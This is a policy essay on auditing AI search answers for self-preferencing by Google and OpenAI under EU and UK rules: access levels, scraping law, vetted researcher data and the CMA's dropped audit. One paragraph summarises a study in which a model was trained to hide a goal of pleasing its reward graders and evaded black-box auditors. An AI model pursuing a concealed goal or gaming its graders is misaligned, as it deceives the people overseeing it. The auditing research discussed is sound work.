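The Digital Markets Act bans a gatekeeper from treating its own services "more favourably" than those of others. That wording concerns treatment, not intent, so if a gatekeeper persistently favoured its own page over an otherwise identical one, that would be good evidence of a breach.

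The UK wording is less clear. Google could say that its system meets the CMA's demand for "the same, objective criteria" because it has no criterion for ownership. But if Google applied the same criteria to the same page twice, the results should differ only by chance, so a steady gap means that something else influenced the choice. Google's best reply would be that the gap reflects reputation, which counts for every source. Swapping in an equally well-known rival would test that reply. The CMA's notes also help publishers, because they describe the aim as ensuring that Google's decisions "lead to" non-discriminatory and objective results. This suggests that the CMA would look at outcomes as well as motives.

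Paragraph 4.a, which lists four facts about a publisher that Google must not "take into account", is harder to interpret. The phrase can describe a system that uses a fact as an input, although it sounds like something done by a person or at least a written rule. The broader reading fits better because software makes nearly all the decisions that the rule covers. If Google limited the phrase to conscious choices, it could escape the duty by handing those choices to a model.

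On that reading, a live test can settle the question without reading anyone's emails. Suppose the auditor has Google change only the record that a newspaper holds a licence, leaving the full text of its articles available. If citations fall, the record must be affecting the system. If they stay level, the newspaper was probably cited for its text. The same test would show nothing about a lawsuit if the system had no record of it.

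Another difficulty is that the rule sets no minimum size for a gap. With enough trials, an auditor could detect a gap of 0.2 percentage points, which is hardly worth a regulator's time. The CMA would have to decide how large a gap justifies action, and a sensible threshold would depend on how many people see the answers and how much the publisher loses.

An unintended effect may also stop being lawful once Google learns of it from a test. Paragraph 4 covers "any decision" related to ranking, and leaving the model unchanged after seeing the results is a decision. Google would have ways to reduce the effect. Song and colleagues trained models on pairs of good and bad choices in which an invented retailer's name appeared on the better product 80% of the time. The models then chose that retailer 70% to 75% of the time when the products were equally good, without being told to prefer it. When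 the researchers instead balanced the training so that Amazon's name appeared equally often on the better and the worse product, an existing preference for Amazon almost disappeared. A provider could balance its training data in the same way for its own brand, or hide owners' names from the model while it chooses among pages and restore them when it writes the links.

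## What auditors need to see

Google can correct an unintended effect only after somebody finds it, and what an auditor can find depends on access. Audit access is the data, systems and permissions that an outside examiner gets to check compliance. It ranges from typing questions into a public website to switching off part of the search engine to see what happens.

### Four levels of access

Public querying means asking the Lisbon question on the ordinary website and saving the page. Bulk querying means sending thousands of questions automatically, often through an API, so the auditor can measure citation shares or swap the labels on pages. Logs are the provider's records of which searches the engine ran and which pages it found, passed to the model and cited in the answer. In a live experiment, the auditor changes one thing inside the working system for a random part of the traffic.

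| Access | Could detect in the Lisbon example | Could not detect |
|---|---|---|
| Public querying | The provider's flight unit has live prices and a button while rivals get a text link; the answer wrongly calls the provider's fare the cheapest | Whether the comparison site is missing from an answer by chance |
| Bulk querying | The comparison site's citation share halves after it sues the provider, while similar sites hold steady; the model cites a fare page more often under the provider's brand | Why the share fell; whether the engine found the site's page at all |
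| Logs | The engine stopped running the search "compare flights to Lisbon"; a rule removed the site before the model saw it; the provider's own fares arrive by a route closed to others | Whether the model would have cited the same page under another owner; what lies behind a low quality score |
| Live experiments | Citations recover when the system can no longer see the record of the lawsuit | Favouritism that ended before the test; the effect of facts that nobody can switch off, such as a twenty-year reputation |

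Auditors need logs because they show where in the process a source disappears. Suppose an auditor asks 1,000 questions about flights. A comparison site that has sued the provider gets 20 citations, and a similar site that hasn't sued gets 80. An auditor who saw only the citations might blame the model. The logs show that the engine found each site for 300 of the questions, but passed the site that sued to the model only 60 times and the other site 240 times. The model cited each site a third of the times it received it, so the gap arose earlier, when the engine cut 50 pages to ten.

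The logs may also record the cause, such as a rule that drops slow pages. If they show only a low score from a ranking model, the auditor needs a live experiment, because the lawsuit could be affecting the score without appearing in the records.

An auditor with logs still has to look at the public page. The logs might record that the answer cited the forum thread, but not that phones hid the link until the user tapped a button.

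### What outside testing misses

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024). Black-box access, which includes both public and bulk querying, lets an auditor send a system inputs and read its outputs. The paper compares it with white-box access, which also lets the auditor examine a model's internal workings and retrain it, and with "outside-the-box" access to documents, code, training data and the company's own test results. Casper and colleagues argued that black-box tests can mislead, give little help in fixing faults, and don't let auditors study a system's components separately.

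A later experiment at Anthropic supports them. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of pleasing the automated graders used in training, even where the graders were wrong. Four teams then tried to discover the goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. One team's failure is weak evidence about black-box testing in general, but a model trained to favour its provider's services would pose a similar problem for an auditor.

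Auditors of answer engines may need a model's weights less than this research suggests, because many of the ways to favour a provider's own flights, such as crawling rivals less often, don't involve the language model. For ranking neutrality, the most useful part of Casper and colleagues' argument is therefore their point about studying components separately. Auditors can do that with logs and live experiments, without the weights.

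Bulk querying also often tests the wrong product. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that an API can return very different sources from the public website. The public product can add its own standing instructions, the user's location and history, and a page layout. Google sells developers access to Gemini models that draw on its search results, but these differ from the AI Overviews on its results pages. An auditor who relies on an API should also collect a smaller sample of real pages to check that the two behave alike.

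Inside access can also mislead if the company controls it. Around the 2020 US election, Meta worked with outside academics on experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, a random group of consenting users got a chronological feed instead of the usual algorithmic one, and on Facebook they saw more content from untrustworthy sources. In 2024, Bagchi and colleagues pointed out in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its usual algorithm during the study that cut the share of untrustworthy news by roughly a quarter. This made the usual feed look better than it normally was. Facebook had also admitted in 2021 that data it supplied to researchers left out about half of its American users.

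A regulator that orders a live experiment should also get a record of everything else the provider changed during the experiment. To check the provider's logs, the regulator could send some of its own questions and compare the logged answers with the ones it received.

### Bans on automated collection

Most auditors can't get logs, so they scrape, using software to collect public pages in bulk. Google's terms ban automated access that ignores its instructions to crawlers, and OpenAI's forbid users to extract output automatically. A researcher who breaks these terms risks losing an account or being sued for breach of contract. Scraping might also break other laws, which would be more serious.

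Christian Sandvig, who proposed auditing online platforms in 2014, helped to settle part of this question in the United States. He and other researchers wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination with fictitious job-seekers, but feared prosecution under the federal anti-hacking law. In March 2020 a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under that law.

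In December 2025 Google turned to copyright law and sued SerpApi, a company that sells data from Google's results pages. Google accuses SerpApi of getting around SearchGuard, a system that blocks automated visitors, and relies on a US ban on breaking technical locks that protect copyrighted works. Google has a fair complaint against a firm that resells pictures and other material that Google licenses. But Google could make the same claim against a researcher who got past SearchGuard to audit AI Overviews. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against an exemption from this ban for research into bias and similar faults in generative AI.

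Some researchers ask volunteers to share what they see, as Agarwal and Sen did with their Chrome extension. This shows the real product, but it is expensive and can't produce thousands of controlled variations of one question. Companies also sometimes object. In 2021 AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin non-profit, shut down a project in which volunteers donated data from their Instagram feeds, after Facebook complained that the project broke its terms.

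European law is now more favourable. Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to let qualifying researchers, including those at non-profits, use data that is publicly accessible on their services. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because its terms forbade such researchers from scraping public data. The right covers only research on systemic risks in the EU, so it does not protect a comparison site that scrapes Google to support its own complaint.

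### Audit and data powers in the EU

Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor can demand all relevant data, enter the company's premises and question its staff, and must give an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The company chooses the auditor, but the Act limits other business between them.

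This access is strong, but the auditor uses it only to check compliance with the Act's own duties, none of which is a ranking neutrality duty. Google Search could get a positive opinion even if its Lisbon answers left out the comparison site because of a lawsuit.

Article 40(4) lets academic and other qualified researchers request data that isn't public. The Commission adopted a delegated act setting out the details in July 2025, and it has applied since 29 October 2025. Researchers apply to a national regulator, which vets them and sends the company a reasoned request. For Google and OpenAI, that regulator is normally Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán. The delegated act's examples of data that researchers may seek include data about recommendations and the results of tests on new features. Researchers can therefore ask for logs and past experiments, but Article 40(4) doesn't let them order new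 experiments.

Vetted researchers' work has to help with understanding systemic risks or with judging what the company does about them. Media pluralism is one of the listed risks, so a study of newspapers missing from AI answers fits well. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to investigate whether AI Overviews harm media pluralism by displacing clicks to news sites. A study of missing fare-comparison sites would be harder to justify, though consumer protection is also on the list. A comparison site couldn't apply for access itself, because vetted researchers must be independent of commercial interests.

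The European Commission gave OpenAI four months, until January 2027, to comply with these duties for ChatGPT. Until then, OpenAI has only the general duties of any search engine under the Act, but the designation already lets the Commission investigate how ChatGPT and any related system work. Researchers can use their data rights from January, but audits will take longer. The companies designated first, in 2023, published their audits about 15 months after their extra duties began. On that timetable, OpenAI's would appear in spring 2028.

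ChatGPT will therefore be fairly open to inspection but have hardly any duty to treat sources equally. In the EU, the Digital Markets Act imposes that duty on Google and gives the Commission the means to check compliance. The Commission can demand access to a gatekeeper's data, algorithms and information about its testing, inspect its premises, require on-the-spot explanations of its systems, and appoint outside experts and auditors to help monitor compliance. The gatekeeper has to demonstrate that it complies, so missing records are a problem for Google as well as the Commission.

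A publisher has none of these powers. It can complain to the Commission or sue in a national court, but it must rely on what it can see from outside.

### The audit that the UK proposed and dropped

In its draft Fair Ranking requirement, published in January 2026, the CMA wanted Google to demonstrate compliance in two ways. Google would set up internal processes that others could audit, including for the effect of commercial arrangements on ranking. It would also submit and publish a baseline compliance audit by a "skilled person", an independent expert whom the CMA can appoint to report on a designated company. The CMA acknowledged that an outsider would cost more than an internal audit, but thought independence had value in itself because publishers didn't trust Google.

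Google called an outside audit unnecessary, inefficient and disproportionate. It said its staff would have to spend time teaching the auditor its policies and procedures instead of improving search. It offered to audit itself, using a framework agreed with the CMA and subject to the CMA's review. It also argued that publishers would have more confidence in an audit supervised by a public body than in one done by a third party paid by Google.

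Google's point about payment is fair, and the audits under the Digital Services Act have the same weakness. Its other main argument was that the CMA had found no evidence of unfair ranking. That is a poor reason not to audit the algorithms, because the CMA had never audited them.

Publishers and travel companies, including Guardian Media Group, Skyscanner and Trainline, supported the independent audit. The European Publishers Council thought even the January proposals relied "excessively" on Google's technical design choices and self-certification.

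In June the CMA dropped the audit, saying it wanted effective monitoring without undue costs. It made the same change to the Publisher Conduct Requirement. Google instead had a month to submit an implementation plan covering its internal policies, how it would monitor and enforce them technically, and who would oversee this. The CMA expects Google to explain how it will apply the non-discrimination duty when it develops and runs AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers have no right to see this plan.

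Google's compliance reports follow every six months for the first year, then annually if the CMA is generally satisfied. Google had wanted annual reports from the start. Each report must contain enough explanation, data and internal documents for the CMA to verify compliance. It must describe Google's technical monitoring, its tests of new features, and what it did about any actual or potential breaches. A nominated officer at Google must declare that they took reasonable steps to check that the report is complete and accurate. The CMA expects to make Google publish a summary or a non-confidential version.

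Google must also describe any internal or external audits it has carried out, including their methods and results, and the CMA's *Publisher CR Compliance Reporting Notice* has the same requirement. But neither notice requires an audit, and the Fair Ranking notice does not require Google to measure citations. Google could submit a report on its policies, staff training and complaint figures without ever testing whether a lawsuit or a licence changes which pages its answers cite. The CMA should probably conclude that it cannot verify compliance from such a report.

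The CMA can still commission a skilled-person report, demand information or open an investigation if it has concerns. Under the draft, the audit would have come first and might have revealed a problem. Now somebody has to produce grounds for concern before an audit happens, and the unfair decisions that are hardest to see from outside are the least likely to provide them.

A later audit also can't fully replace a baseline. If a newspaper sues Google in 2027 and then loses half its citations, an auditor will want to know how the system treated it before the dispute. An audit in 2026 could have recorded this, or at least checked that Google was keeping the records. The CMA could still avoid most of this problem by telling Google now which logs to keep and for how long.

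Under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, the CMA can require a designated company to vary its usual conduct or perform a specified test in order to produce information. Vetted researchers in the EU have no power that goes this far. The CMA could use its power to order the live experiment in which Google hides the record of a lawsuit from part of its system. The threat of such an order might encourage careful internal testing more than a single baseline audit would have.

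### What publishers can see for themselves

Publishers could supply some of the grounds for concern, because the Publisher Conduct Requirement gives them data about their own pages. Paragraph 7 of the CMA's notice requires "clear and detailed metrics" on how users engage with a publisher's content in AI features. According to the CMA's *Publisher CR Interpretative Notes*, the data should cover impressions (how often an AI feature displayed the publisher's content) and clicks through to the publisher's website. Google must also give publishers a way to identify those clicks when they arrive.

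If clicks from AI answers are marked, the newspaper in the Lisbon example can find out whether those visitors stay, subscribe or leave at once. The CMA chose this method over requiring Google to produce its own measure of click quality, partly because publishers would trust their own figures more.

When Google introduced its report for site owners to a limited number of sites, the report offered only impressions, which owners could break down by page, country, date and device. It does not list the questions users asked, so a newspaper can see that its impressions fell but not whether people asked fewer questions about its subjects.

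The biggest dispute was over separate figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Many publishers asked for them because people use the two features differently. Google replied that users increasingly move between them in one session, and that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. The CMA settled for combined figures.

A combined figure can hide a large change. Suppose a newspaper's pages appear 90,000 times in AI Overviews in May, with a 2% click rate, and 10,000 times in AI Mode, with a 0.5% click rate. In June they appear 50,000 times in each, with the same click rates.

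| | AI Overviews | AI Mode | Combined impressions | Combined clicks | Combined click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,850 | 1.85% |
| June | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 1,250 | 1.25% |

The newspaper has lost nearly half its appearances in AI Overviews, but its report shows steady impressions and a falling click rate. It might conclude that its headlines had become less attractive and never ask why it appears less often in AI Overviews. Users may have moved to AI Mode, or Google may have changed how it selects sources for AI Overviews. The newspaper would need separate figures for AI Overviews to see the drop and look into its cause.

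The CMA also rejected requests for more detail on Google's crawling and on the kinds of question that trigger an answer, because the metrics are meant to help publishers decide whether to opt out. They are probably adequate for that purpose, but they are weak for detecting discrimination, since each publisher sees only its own pages and has no baseline for comparison.

Publishers could partly solve this by pooling their figures. If 30 national newspapers shared their monthly impressions, and one paper's impressions fell by 40% after it sued Google while the others' fell by 5%, the CMA would have a good reason to demand the logs. The country breakdown would help show whether the fall was confined to the UK. A trade association could hold the data so that competitors don't see each other's traffic.

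### Trade secrets, privacy and cost

Google's objections about spammers and competitors apply mostly to publishing details, not to showing them in confidence to an auditor who reports to a regulator. The UK already works this way, with a full report for the CMA and a reduced one for the public. Google itself proposed an annual report that would explain a sample of changes to the CMA in confidence.

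Under the Digital Services Act, a company can ask the regulator to amend a researcher's data request if granting it would seriously endanger security or trade secrets, but the company must propose another way to provide data that would serve the purpose. The delegated act allows for secure environments, in which researchers analyse the data without taking it away. Casper and colleagues likewise suggested combining technical, physical and legal safeguards, such as supervised on-site access and contracts with penalties for leaks.

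These arrangements still depend on trust, because a newspaper that sees only "no breach found" has to trust the auditor. A better public summary would give the number of queries, the type of test, the size of any gap and its margin of error. A newspaper could learn a great deal from a sentence such as "hiding licence records changed citation rates by less than one percentage point", which would be of no use to spammers.

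Privacy is a stronger objection, at least to logs of real queries. People type their illnesses, debts and neighbours' names into search engines. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and reporters soon identified one woman from her searches. Removing names is not enough, because the queries can identify the person. The American order requiring Google to share search data with competitors needs privacy safeguards for the same reason.

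Auditors of ranking rarely need to know what particular people asked. They can write their own questions, have the provider run them through the live system, and get the full record of searches, retrieved pages and citations for those questions alone. This record would contain no user data. Since the provider could recognise these questions, auditors should also send some anonymously and compare the answers. To find out how common each type of question is, they need only totals, such as the share of UK searches about flights.

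Live experiments give some users a different answer, but search companies run such experiments all the time. A test that only hides a publisher's licence from the ranking system would rarely harm someone looking for a flight.

The CMA estimated the cost of its whole requirement, as first proposed, at up to £15 million over five years, or £3 million a year. It put Google's search advertising revenue from UK users at between £10 billion and £20 billion, so the yearly cost would be at most about 0.03% of that. Google said the estimate was far too low and pointed to its spending on a monitoring trustee, an outside supervisor, in one French case. The published version of its response leaves out the sum. By Google's account, much of the trustee's work was handling publishers' complaints, so the figure would be a poor guide to the price of one audit.

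A French case also shows why a regulator might want an outside monitor. In March 2024 the French competition authority fined Google €250 million for breaking commitments made in a dispute with news publishers, partly because Google had not cooperated properly with the trustee monitoring those commitments.

Much of the work in an audit falls on the engineers who extract data and explain systems, and a regulator can reduce it by checking less at a time. Each year, the CMA could ask for live tests of the four facts in paragraph 4.a on a few thousand queries, and ask for logs only where a test finds a gap. Google already runs so many search tests that a few more would hardly slow it down.
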